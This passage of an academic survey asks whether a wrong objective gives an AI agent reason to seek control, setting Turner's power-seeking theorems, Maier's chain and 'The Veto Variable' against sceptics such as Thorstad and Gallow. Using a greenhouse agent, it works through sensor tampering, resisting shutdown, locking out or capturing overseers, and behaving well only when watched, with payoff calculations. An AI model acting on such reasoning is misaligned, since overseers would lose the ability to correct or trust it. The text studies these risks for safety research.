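The remaining approach is to treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wants, instead of as the goal itself. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the proxy is the reward function that a designer writes. Designers usually choose a reward with particular training situations in mind, so it is good evidence about those situations and weaker evidence about others. The agent infers which true objectives would have led a designer to choose that reward, then avoids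 plans that would be bad under some of them. The paper's experiments suggest that this can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking when the agent meets new conditions.

The greenhouse owner chose the greenness score when the camera had no filter. An agent that took this into account would recognise that her choice gives little evidence of how she would value a high score from a filtered camera.

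Suppose the agent considers two possible objectives, healthy plants and a green picture. Tending the plants is worth 0.7 under either. Fitting the filter and neglecting the plants is worth 1 if she wanted a green picture and 0.2 if she wanted healthy plants. An agent that maximises the average will choose the filter if it thinks there is more than a 62.5% chance that she wanted a green picture. A cautious agent that looks at the worst case will tend the plants as long as it considers both objectives possible.

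So uncertainty alone may not remove the motive to tamper, and caution helps only if the true objective is among those the agent considers. As in Arbital's example, an agent that had learned all it could about a wrongly defined target would no longer treat the owner's objections as evidence.

The agent might also be able to both tend the plants and fit the filter. Doing both is worth 0.7 if the owner wanted healthy plants and 1 if she wanted a green picture, so it is never worse than tending the plants alone. The agent then has a reason to fit the filter even if it thinks she probably didn't want a green picture. The filter loses this advantage if it prevents the agent from noticing disease, or if the agent also considers that the owner may want an honest picture.

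## The view that any wrong objective, pursued hard enough, leads to seeking control

On the third view, almost any objective gives a capable agent some reason to keep running and to gather resources. A greenhouse agent needs electricity, a working arm and a computer that stays on, whether its objective is a high score, healthy plants or just pots arranged by size. If so, a designer who gets the objective wrong should expect the agent to resist correction.

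### Goals that serve almost any other goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was designed carefully. He said it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of these could help it win. *The Veto Variable* quotes him describing such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

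Omohundro's list includes drives to improve oneself, protect oneself, acquire resources and preserve one's utility function, the formula an agent uses to rank outcomes. It also includes a drive to prevent "counterfeit utility", a high reading on the agent's own measure of success without actual success, such as a filter over the greenhouse camera would produce. Omohundro's agent therefore guards its measure against tampering, whereas the reward-seeking agent that Cohen and colleagues describe would tamper with its own.

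The usual form of the general thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals are "convergent", meaning that reaching them would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many situations. He named self-preservation, better thinking, better technology, more resources and "goal-content integrity", which means keeping one's present final goals. This last goal would lead the agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds to stop its owner from correcting its reward function.

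These arguments were informal, and critics replied that people were attributing human instincts to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

### Counting the end states

Suppose an agent has two buttons. The first shuts it down permanently. The second opens a hallway with three rooms, and the agent will stay forever in the room it picks. Each of the four possible end states has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent knows the rewards and cares only about its long-run average reward.

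Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one lies behind the second button three times in four. With n rooms, the probability is

$$P(\text{second button}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With 9 rooms it is 90%, and with 99 rooms it is 99%. The rewards include no bonus for survival. The agent presses the second button to get to a room, which it can't do if it has shut itself down.

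The result depends on patience. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Give the hallway a reward of its own, and let all five rewards be uniform between 0 and 1. The agent then compares the shutdown reward, s, with

$$(1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma \max(a,b,c)$$

where h is the hallway's reward and a, b and c are the rooms' rewards. On average h is 1/2 and the highest of the three is 3/4, so the agent presses the second button with probability 1/2 + γ/4. An agent with no interest in the future presses either button equally often. At γ = 0.9, the figure is 72.5%.

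Designers don't choose rewards at random, but Turner and colleagues' results don't depend on random choice. Take any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign them to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and one of the rooms gets it in the other eighteen. In the theorems, "most reward functions" means that, for any set of numbers, at least as many of these rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

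Their main theorem extends this to larger environments. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and certain symmetry conditions hold, an agent that maximises average reward tends to end up in the larger set. Since shutdown is a single state with no exits, such agents tend to avoid it when other long-run outcomes are available. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, an optimal player avoids running into a nearby ghost under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

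#### What counts as power

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V* is the best total reward the agent can expect from state s, with later rewards counting for less. The formula subtracts the reward for s itself because the agent can't control already being there. The fraction in front keeps the scale the same for patient and impatient agents. In the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the hallway 3/4. An action seeks power, compared with an alternative, if it leads to states with more power.

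An optimal agent doesn't necessarily seek power. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. This is possible because power measures how much an agent could gain on average, not how often an action is best. An action that helps a few goals enormously but slightly hinders most others can raise the average and still usually be the wrong choice.

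Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal agents in finite environments that the agents can fully observe. They conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power reduces other agents' power. Sceptics question how much can be learned about real systems' objectives by counting possible ones.

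### Agents that do not optimise

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that decision-makers tend to seek power if they are retargetable, which is a much weaker condition than the maximising suggested by "pursued hard enough". A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its utility function, redirects it from one kind of outcome to another.

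In the example with two buttons, take any utility function under which the agent chooses shutdown. Swap the utility of shutdown with that of the first room, and the agent goes to the first room instead. The same works for the second and third rooms. Every setting that leads to shutdown therefore has three partners that lead elsewhere, and no two such settings share a partner. Among the rearrangements of any utility function,

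$$\#\{\text{settings that lead to a room}\} \ge 3 \times \#\{\text{settings that lead to shutdown}\}$$

The general theorem replaces 3 with n, the number of such swaps that the decision-maker allows. The proof does not assume that the agent chooses the best outcome. It covers a broad range of procedures that rely only on the expected utility of outcomes, and some that ignore utility, such as picking an end state at random. It does not cover an agent that shuts itself down whatever its settings.

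Settling for a good proxy score instead of the highest one can limit the damage from a bad proxy, but it doesn't remove the agent's reason to stay on. When very high scores are misleading, an agent that wants V has reason to stop early, but it still has to be running to get a good score. Suppose there are four end states, one of which is shutdown, with utilities of 10, 8, 3 and 1 in some order, and the agent picks at random among those above 5. Averaged over all the possible orders, it chooses shutdown a quarter of the time, exactly as often as an agent that always picks the 10.

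Choosing a random end state is different from taking random actions. Somebody who turns a steering wheel at random doesn't arrive at a random destination, and a Pac-Man who moves at random soon meets a ghost. An agent tends to seek control only if it can reach the outcomes that require it to survive.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for treasure could not make it go to another room. They compare it with an imagined algorithm that can explore three more rooms, and so can reach a sword as well as the key in the first room. If that algorithm stays in the first room because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword.

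Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks. On this account, the number of outcomes an agent can bring about matters more than how hard it optimises its score. They also acknowledge that power-seeking isn't always a fault, since the owners of a map-making robot would want it to keep itself running.

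### From imperfect training to resisting correction

Maier and colleagues connect these ideas to Goodhart's law in a chain of five links.

The first is that training doesn't produce a model that fully satisfies its objective. They divide the shortfall between a trained model's loss and the lowest possible loss into three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(f_{\text{trained}}) - \mathcal{L}(f_{\text{best}}) = \text{optimisation} + \text{estimation} + \text{approximation error}$$

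Optimisation error arises because the search stops before it finds the best available model. Approximation error arises because no finite model can represent every function. Estimation error arises because designers train on a limited sample of situations. For example, a program trained mostly on images of insects on leaves may learn to recognise the leaves and then miss an insect on a bare wall.

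The second link is that even perfect training would maximise the objective the designers wrote down rather than what they wanted. Maier and colleagues argue that some gap between the two is inevitable, because people's preferences are vague, depend on context and differ between people. They add that even one person's preferences may be too inconsistent for any formula to capture.

Third, the gap between the proxy and the target becomes harmful when the proxy is optimised hard enough. Mathematicians have proved for certain distributions that the target eventually falls as selection for the proxy grows stronger. Whether the target falls depends on how common very large errors are compared with very large true values. Nobody can measure this for AI systems that do many kinds of work, and Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default". They also argue that nobody can tell in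 advance when the target will start to fall.

The fourth link is that optimising for general, independent agents favours convergent instrumental goals, because systems that stay functional and are hard to modify score higher. Designers can't simply forbid these goals in the objective, because they would first have to define them formally, and by the first link the trained system might still pursue them.

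The fifth link follows from the fourth. Oversight rules out some ways to get a high score, so optimisation favours agents that get round it. Once such agents are capable enough, people can no longer contain them. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need to limit optimisation, which they could do by stopping training early or restricting what a model can represent.

| Link | Standing |
|---|---|
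| Training misses its objective | The formula is exact; experience supports the claim that some error always remains |
| The objective misses what designers want | Argued |
| The gap becomes harmful under pressure | Proved for some distributions; assumed to be the likely case for general AI systems |
| Capable agents acquire convergent goals | Assumed, with support from theorems about idealised agents |
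| Agents resist correction | Argued, on the assumption that the fourth link holds |

The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. One of Maier and colleagues' own examples is a program trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race. Its score no longer matched what the designers wanted, but the program did not try to acquire resources or to stop anyone from switching it off. To do that, an agent must also be able to recognise that people might intervene and to plan around them.

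The first link is also in tension with the fourth. If training often misses its objective, it may also fail to find the strategies that keep a system running. Both links can be true, since a system can be slightly off target and still highly competent. But the errors that give an agent the wrong goal don't by themselves make it good at pursuing that goal. Training also rewards resistance directly only in situations where resistance raises the score. In other situations, the agent would have to work out for itself that resisting helps, or carry the habit over.

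### What Goodhart's law contributes

In the example with two buttons, the three rooms are just as attractive if the reward measures exactly what the owner wants. The objectives counted in the theorems also include both correct and mistaken ones. Goodhart's law therefore explains why an agent might come into conflict with the people who would correct it, but not why power is useful to the agent.

The circle used earlier to illustrate extremal Goodhart can show where that conflict begins. Suppose the agent wants a high U and its owner wants a high V. Expected V rises with U until U reaches 3.7, where V peaks at about 2.7, so up to that point the owner has no reason to hold the agent back. At U = 4.5, V is about 2.0, and pulling the agent back to 3.7 would gain her 0.7 and lose the agent 0.8. At U = 5, V is zero, and the same move would gain her 2.7 and lose the agent 1.3. Optimising U further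 past 3.7 therefore gives her a stronger reason to intervene and the agent a stronger reason to stop her.

Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise does not create this kind of conflict, because the option with the highest score is still the owner's best choice.

#### Utility and attainable utility

Goodhart's law concerns what happens to V, whereas power concerns what people could still achieve. Turner distinguishes a fall in utility from a fall in attainable utility. Suppose 80 of the greenhouse owner's plants are healthy, and she could raise the number to 95 by improving the ventilation. The agent takes over the ventilation system to cool its lamps and won't give it back. She still has 80 healthy plants, so her utility is the same, but the most she can attain has fallen from 95 to 80. Counting only the healthy plants would not reveal this loss.

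An agent pursuing one objective does not have to reduce everything else. If it lowered the number of pots facing east, it would raise the number that don't, and there is no general reason to expect one change rather than the other. Unlike such arbitrary quantities, what people value is likely to suffer from a large disturbance, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If the agent also takes resources they would need to repair the damage, their attainable utility falls as well.

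The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the argument about power explicitly conditional. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* summarises it, he considers highly capable agents whose objectives could conflict with human interests and whose strategies could favour greater control over their environment. A bad proxy can create such a conflict, but it doesn't follow that more control would help the agent. If the greenhouse score gives too much weight to tomatoes, for example, the agent may simply overwater them with the tap it already has.

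### Human override as a cost

*The Veto Variable* offers a more direct argument that does not rely on counting objectives. If people can change, limit or stop an agent's goal at any time, that possibility reduces how much of the goal the agent can expect to achieve. Let X be what the agent would achieve if nobody intervened, v the chance of an intervention, and L the loss to its goal if one occurs:

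$$\text{expected achievement} = X - vL$$

Suppose a greenhouse agent would score 100 on its objective without interference, but there is a 10% chance that the gardener will intervene and lower its score by 60. Its expected score is 94, and halving the chance of intervention would raise that to 97. An agent can gain in the same way from making interference less likely whenever its goal takes time and requires it to keep running.

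The paper calls the claim "nearly analytic" once all its conditions are in place, so most of the dispute is about the conditions. One is that the agent must be "settled", meaning that it doesn't expect the overseers to tell it anything useful about its goal or to catch its mistakes. Suppose instead that the gardener's intervention still loses the agent 60 but also prevents errors that would have lost it 80. Each intervention now brings a net gain of 20, so the agent can expect 102 and would do worse by keeping her away.

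An agent that uses its score as a guide may value the gardener's corrections in this way, but one that wants a high score and has fitted the filter would not. The argument also doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which for some pairs of outcomes neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. One proposal for making AI systems accept shutdown is to give them such preferences.

Even when override is a cost, the agent may do best to accept it. It could also make itself indispensable, influence the overseers, or remove their power to intervene. Compared with simply complying, the net gain from trying one of these is

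$$R = q\Delta - c - p\,(d' - d)$$

Here q is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and Δ is how much of the loss the agent recovers if it does. The attempt uses up c and has a chance p of provoking an intervention, in which case the agent loses d′ instead of the d = vL it already expected to lose.

Suppose the greenhouse agent's expected loss is 6, as before (all numbers here are invented). It could lock the gardener out, with a 60% chance of recovering 5, a 30% chance of provoking an intervention that would lose it 60, and an effort worth 1. The net gain is 3 − 1 − 16.2 = −14.2. Or it could grow her prize tomatoes so that she comes to rely on it. If that has a 50% chance of recovering 3, takes an effort worth 0.5 and provokes nobody, the net gain is 1. This agent therefore does better by being useful than by locking her out, although its reason is still to make her less likely to interfere.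 Trying to remove people altogether has a further drawback, because they supply the electricity and repairs.

*The Veto Variable* also applies the argument to an agent that correctly aims at human welfare. Such an agent can't benefit from getting rid of humanity. But only a small group of people can switch it off, and they may do so for reasons unrelated to welfare, such as legal liability or commercial competition. The agent may then gain by making them less likely to switch it off.

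An agent could avoid intervention by earning its overseers' trust, in which case they see accurately what it does and choose not to intervene. It could also capture them by distorting what they see or narrowing their options. An objective that adds up everyone's welfare does little to rule out capture if only the overseers count as harmed, because eight thousand overseers in a population of eight billion, for example, are only one person in a million.

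The paper accepts that this reasoning fails if the objective forbids manipulation outright, or if it counts the loss of accountable government as a harm to everyone. Many people value having a say over the systems that govern them. If V includes that, an objective that omits it is another proxy rather than the correct objective.

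## The view that most proxy failures give no reason to seek control

The three views so far describe agents that would gain from control. Sceptics reply that an ordinary proxy failure can happen without such an agent, and that people who expect one assume too much about what goals machines will have. Turner partly agrees with the sceptics, although his theorems are the main formal support for the third view.

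### A boat that goes in circles

The boat-racing program that went in circles to collect points is a good example for the sceptics, because it would have gained nothing by stopping its designers from correcting the reward.

The philosopher Thorstad mentions two similar cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In one, designers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick when it let go. The system learned to turn the red brick upright and drop it. In the other, an agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. The agent tampered with its own sensor by covering it, but this gave it no power over anyone.

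Adding numbers to the boat race shows when a program would gain by blocking its designers. Suppose a race lasts ten minutes and circling earns 20 points a minute. If the designers watch a replay afterwards and then change the reward, the change doesn't affect the score in the current race, so a program that maximises points in that race has no reason to prevent it. If they instead watch live, with a 30% chance of stopping the boat halfway, the program expects to lose 30 of its 200 points. If it could block the stop signal and lose only 5 points in the time that took, its expected score would rise by 25 points.

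Three things must be true before it would do so. The correction has to fall within the period over which the program counts its points. The program also needs an action that affects the stop signal, which a program that can only steer and accelerate a boat lacks. And it has to find out that the action helps. It might infer this from what it knows about people, or learn it by trial and error if the designers often stopped the boat during training and some manoeuvre happened to prevent stops. Tampering requires less, since the tomato agent needed only a measure it could affect and a way to discover the bucket.

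The best reply is that designers often supply these conditions on purpose. An agent that manages a greenhouse for a season needs a long horizon, access to equipment and some knowledge of the people who work there. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an agent trained on an open-ended game will probably avoid ending the game, because it can't affect its reward afterwards. A language model set up to plan towards goals may likewise reason that continuing to run is the best way to make sure it finishes its task.

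The sceptics are right that a broken link between the proxy and the true goal does not by itself give an agent reason to seek control. That is reassuring about an agent steering a boat in a video game, but much less so about one that works for weeks on the same computer as its monitoring software.

### Useful things that agents don't pursue

Thorstad's main complaint is that writers on power-seeking move from a weak claim to much stronger ones. He distinguishes three:

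- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for many goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: many intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

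The step from usefulness to pursuit matters for any kind of control. The step to catastrophe matters less here, because a greenhouse agent that locks the gardener out for a week seeks control without threatening humanity. Someone could reject Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and still expect agents to seek control in this way.

Thorstad also argues that an AI system's objective would have to be badly wrong for it to disempower people. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned under common definitions, but it would be very unlikely to seize power to promote tea drinking. A system would disempower people only if it gave far too little weight to the harm of doing so, or valued something else so highly that feasible gains in it outweighed that harm.

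This is a good objection to the phrase "any wrong objective", but it is weaker when the agent cares only about the proxy. The greenhouse score gives no weight to the gardener's authority, so even a small gain in greenness would outweigh her losing it.

Thorstad doubts that designers would give a highly capable system such a bare objective. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model said it would not and gave moral reasons. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad says that many arguments describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against it, a difficulty he calls the "wise fool problem".

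However, an agent can understand a reason without acting on it. One that wants a high score may know that the owner wants healthy plants and still pursue the score. Thorstad accepts that someone could argue that capable agents will lack moral motivation, but insists that they must give the argument rather than assume its conclusion. GPT-4o's answer shows what it says when asked, which is weaker evidence of what a system would do during a task than observing it at work.

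### Counting reward functions

In Turner's example with four end states, 18 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards give the highest reward to a room rather than to shutdown. Thorstad objects that such counts are irrelevant to an agent's motivation. An agent whose highest reward is for shutdown will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would have kept it running.

A defender might answer that the agent was lucky to get those rewards and could easily have had others. Thorstad replies with an example in which he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. He values these acts at 1, −100, −150 and −500 respectively. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts, 18 would make a crime his best option. But it isn't mostly luck that he helps her, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning made those other arrangements unlikely.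 Likewise, designers don't choose an AI system's objective at random.

He also shows that the count is easy to reverse by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With 97 such states and three rooms, the best of the 100 is in Dreamland 97% of the time, so most reward functions now favour going there. If this would work on real agents, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. But a sophisticated agent might see that the dream states are all much alike and not go there, in which case the number of states was a poor guide to an agent's choices in the original example too.

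The best answer to Dreamland is to consider what the agent's goal is about instead of counting outcomes. An agent that cares about a greenhouse can bring about many outcomes that differ by its own standard if it stays on, but hardly any if it is counting sheep. This gives it a reason to stay on, but the reason comes from an assumption about the agent's goal, which Thorstad says the theorems leave out.

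#### What random desires favour

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires, and asks what would follow. Her desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out, representing how much she likes it. These numbers all have the same expected value, and each is as likely to fall a given amount above that value as below it. Learning how much she likes one outcome reveals nothing about how much she likes the others.

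For any two actions in a one-off decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing the Macarena. Gallow allows Sia to care about how she spends her time as well as the final result. If she wants to calculate digits of π, she may not want to take time off to acquire resources. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to hoard anything.

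Gallow does find three biases. One is towards actions that leave less to chance. If her desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then the expected utility of an action A varies, from one possible Sia to another, with standard deviation

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_{W} P_A(W)^2}$$

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to outcome W. For an action with a certain result this is σ, and for one with four equally likely results it is σ/2. The more widely an action's expected utility varies, the more often it is the best available, and also the worst. Given one action with a certain result and two with four equally likely results each, Sia picks the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving oneself generally leaves less to chance.

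Another bias is towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b. If she keeps her desires, she will pick whichever she likes more, but if she changes them, she is certain to pick a. She is comparing the better of two outcomes with a third, so if each of the three is equally likely to be the one she likes most, she keeps her desires two times in three.

The last bias is towards having more choices later, as Turner's results would suggest. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for any one of nine others, she usually waits. But this isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines Sia choosing between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. With up to ten rounds there are eleven possible plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan, the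 chance that she risks her life is ten in eleven.

These results weaken the claim that nearly all goals favour gathering power. They also support a part of the third view that concerns correction, because Gallow grants that Sia may resist a shutdown whose purpose is to change her desires. But he warns that a bias towards an action doesn't make the action likely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but rarely choose either.

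#### Goals that fit the training record

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit what the agent did in training. This answers the complaint that designers don't choose goals at random.

Their "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function for which the trained agent's behaviour was optimal in the situations it met during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, designers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The agent's behaviour in training was consistent with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When testers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

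The agent then enters a new situation, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to states that it also never visited in training. Suppose its goal gives a reward of 10 for shutdown and 1 for being in a certain room. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can stay in the room and collect that reward repeatedly. The discounted number of visits it can expect is

$$N_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1}\,\mathbb{1}(s_t = \text{room})\right]$$

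where the last symbol is 1 whenever the agent is in the room at step t and 0 otherwise. If the agent reaches the room at the third step and never leaves, this is γ²/(1 − γ), or 8.1 when γ is 0.9. Shutdown is worth 10 and the room 8.1, so the agent shuts down. Swap the two rewards and shutdown is worth 1 while the room is worth 81, so it stays on. The swap changes nothing in the training record, because the agent visited neither state in training, and so both goals belong to the set.

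As in Turner and Tadepalli's argument, each room that benefits a patient agent in this way allows another swap, so with n such rooms the agent does better by staying on under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. The agent must be patient because at γ = 0.5 it can expect only half a discounted visit to the room, so the swap no longer guarantees that the agent stays on.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions that they would like others to relax:

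- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random choice from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The agent values later rewards highly.
- The agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

Some of these assumptions rule out familiar cases. The fourth excludes an agent that loses a point for every hour a job remains unfinished, and which may therefore prefer to shut down. The last also excludes an agent that can return to its normal work from the new situation.

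The result depends most on the assumption of a random choice, and CoinRun is evidence against that assumption. In levels with a misplaced coin, the agent continued a simple pattern that had worked before rather than picking up an arbitrary goal. If trained systems usually extend patterns like this, counting the compatible goals is not a way to work out how likely each one is. *The Veto Variable* concedes that the result replaces one idealisation with another, and leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

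Designers could also shut the agent down often during training and reward it for complying. That would remove from the set every goal that favours resisting in those situations, but not a goal that favours complying only while people are watching. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a very capable system with such a goal would behave well in training to avoid penalties. The reward for that behaviour would then reinforce the goal.

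Krakovna and Kramar therefore show that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new situations. But their figure of n/(n + 1) is a share of possible goals, and nobody has shown that it is also the probability that a trained system will resist.

### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goal?

Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes keeping one's present goals, and Gallow's results give that item some support. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that it doesn't belong on the list. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold for any end.

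Suppose the greenhouse agent wants a high score and takes the means to it until noon, when it gives up that goal. After noon it has no duty to pursue a high score, because it no longer has the goal. Giving up the goal leads to a lower score, but the agent hasn't been irrational about means, because it never failed to take the means required by a goal it had at the time.

In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way describes a related idea in philosophy, the "wide-scope" requirement either to intend the necessary means to an end or not to intend the end. Someone who plans to run a marathon but won't train can meet this requirement by deciding to train or by giving up the marathon.

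An agent might still have a moral reason to keep its goals. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a co-author says that an agent that believes an outcome is wrong might have reason not to adopt goals that would lead it to cause that outcome. But the convergence thesis doesn't assume that there are moral facts, so its defenders can't use this reason.

The best reply is that predicting what an agent will do is different from judging what it would be rational to do. Suppose the agent expects to score 98 an hour for the next 100 hours if it keeps its goal. If it lets the owner change the goal to plant health, it will take off the filter and score 70 an hour. A planner that ranks actions by the score they lead to will put refusing 2,800 points ahead, so it will refuse whether or not agreeing would be irrational.

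The timing argument also looks weaker when someone else makes the change. If the owner announces at nine o'clock that she will alter the goal at noon, the agent still has the goal of getting a high score for three hours, and it could lock the door to stop her. If it does nothing, it seems to be neglecting a means to a goal it still has.

The timing argument gives no reason to expect an agent to leave its measure unprotected. When the gardener removes the filter, she doesn't change the agent's goal. The agent will want a high score just as much afterwards but will get a lower one. The same applies to an agent that wants healthy plants and protects a clean lens.

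Rewriting the greenness program falls between the two. If the agent wants whatever number the program produces, a stricter program lowers its score without changing its goal, so it has a reason to object. If it wants greenness as the present program defines it, the rewrite is a threat only if it changes what the agent will want later, for example through further training. The timing argument applies to this second agent. Southan and colleagues therefore don't address most of the case for tampering, and they weaken the case for resisting correction mainly when the correction changes what the agent wants.

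### Reward as a training signal

Cohen's interviewers cited Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* against the second view, because an agent trained by reward need not want reward. Krakovna and Kramar cite it to support the point that a trained agent may not learn to optimise its training reward. *The Veto Variable* accepts it as a general caution against inferring how trained systems behave from how optimal ones would.

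One of the simplest training rules shows why. After a network takes an action a in situation s and receives reward r, training changes the network's adjustable numbers, θ, by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here η is a small step size, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the same action more likely in the same situation. The reward determines how much the numbers change. The rule doesn't require the network to represent, predict or want reward. A high reward strengthens whatever computation produced the action, which may be a habit of watering dry pots.

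It also follows that this rule can't directly reinforce an action that the agent never takes. Suppose the greenhouse agent trains for 10,000 hours. If it has a one in a million chance of trying the filter in any hour, there is only about a 1% chance that it ever does. If the hourly chance is one in a thousand, it will almost certainly try the filter at least once. The filter would earn the highest reward in both cases, but the agent can learn to use it only after trying it.

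An agent that waters out of habit has no reason to investigate where its reward comes from, and finding out that the reward follows the picture wouldn't change what it does. For such an agent, the argument for tampering is missing a step it needs. Thorstad similarly distinguishes the function that designers reward during training from any function that the system learns to optimise internally.

But a learned shortcut can still give an agent reason to control something. Thorstad's other paper describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys as well, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Such an agent would gain nothing from forging its score, but it could benefit from a locked room where nobody else can spend its keys. By the diagram test, it could have a control incentive over anything within its influence that affects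 how many keys it holds.

The greenhouse agent could similarly come to want a green picture without caring about the recorded number. It would fit the filter and might guard it, but would have no reason to edit the score. If it had only a habit of fitting filters, it would replace one that the gardener took down but wouldn't plan to keep her out, unless locking the door had also earned reward in training.

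Some agents could also pursue reward as a means to another goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes systems that do this during training. They would have reason to keep their score high for as long as people used it to decide what to change in them.

Turner's point therefore weakens the second view more than the third. It makes a takeover of the reward signal less likely in systems that never learned to care about reward. It doesn't rule out control of keys, pictures or anything else that a system has learned to care about, so designers also have to find out what that is.

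### Ends that people impose

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, disputes a different assumption, that self-preservation and gathering resources are faults in an AI system. He starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is, whereas a bed has its purpose only because people made it to sleep on and use it that way. If the bed burns, it does so because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie treats an AI system as a complex artefact whose ends come from design, training and deployment.

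Aristotle's term "hypothetical necessity" refers to what must be in place to achieve an end. If the greenhouse agent is to water plants throughout August, the pump must have power throughout August. This doesn't require the agent to fear losing power. On this structural reading, an imposed end that takes a long time to achieve makes certain conditions necessary, and the system will tend to secure them.

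Fourie adds a contingent reading, on which similar behaviour arises by accident. Training methods, users' requests, infrastructure and the place of deployment can together produce behaviour that looks like an instrumental goal, even though the end imposed on the agent never required it. For example, an agent might lock the greenhouse door every night because of a bug in its schedule. Fourie concludes that people should accept instrumental goals as features of advanced AI systems and manage them, instead of trying to eliminate them as failures.

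The account explains why an owner may welcome some of these tendencies, since she wants the pump to keep running. But it is a classification, not evidence about what systems do, and Fourie notes that the evidence on instrumental goals is limited.

His conclusion is also stronger than hypothetical necessity supports, because different ends require different things. Watering the plants requires power for the pump, but it doesn't require keeping the gardener away from the off switch. If the imposed end is to water the plants until she says stop, that end includes letting her say it. Designers can also shorten the agent's horizon, or exclude from its objective any effects that come through her access to the switch, and either change can remove a particular incentive. The accidental cases need more ordinary remedies, such as checking the logs and fixing the schedule.

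## How much optimisation a proxy can bear, and what limits on it achieve

Designers who can't remove an agent's reason to seek control might still limit how hard it pursues its score, in the hope that a milder agent won't try to take control. The third view assumes that hard optimisation of a proxy usually ends badly, which sceptics doubt. Theorems support each side, because the outcome depends on what the proxy leaves out and how large its errors can be.

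### Features that the proxy leaves out

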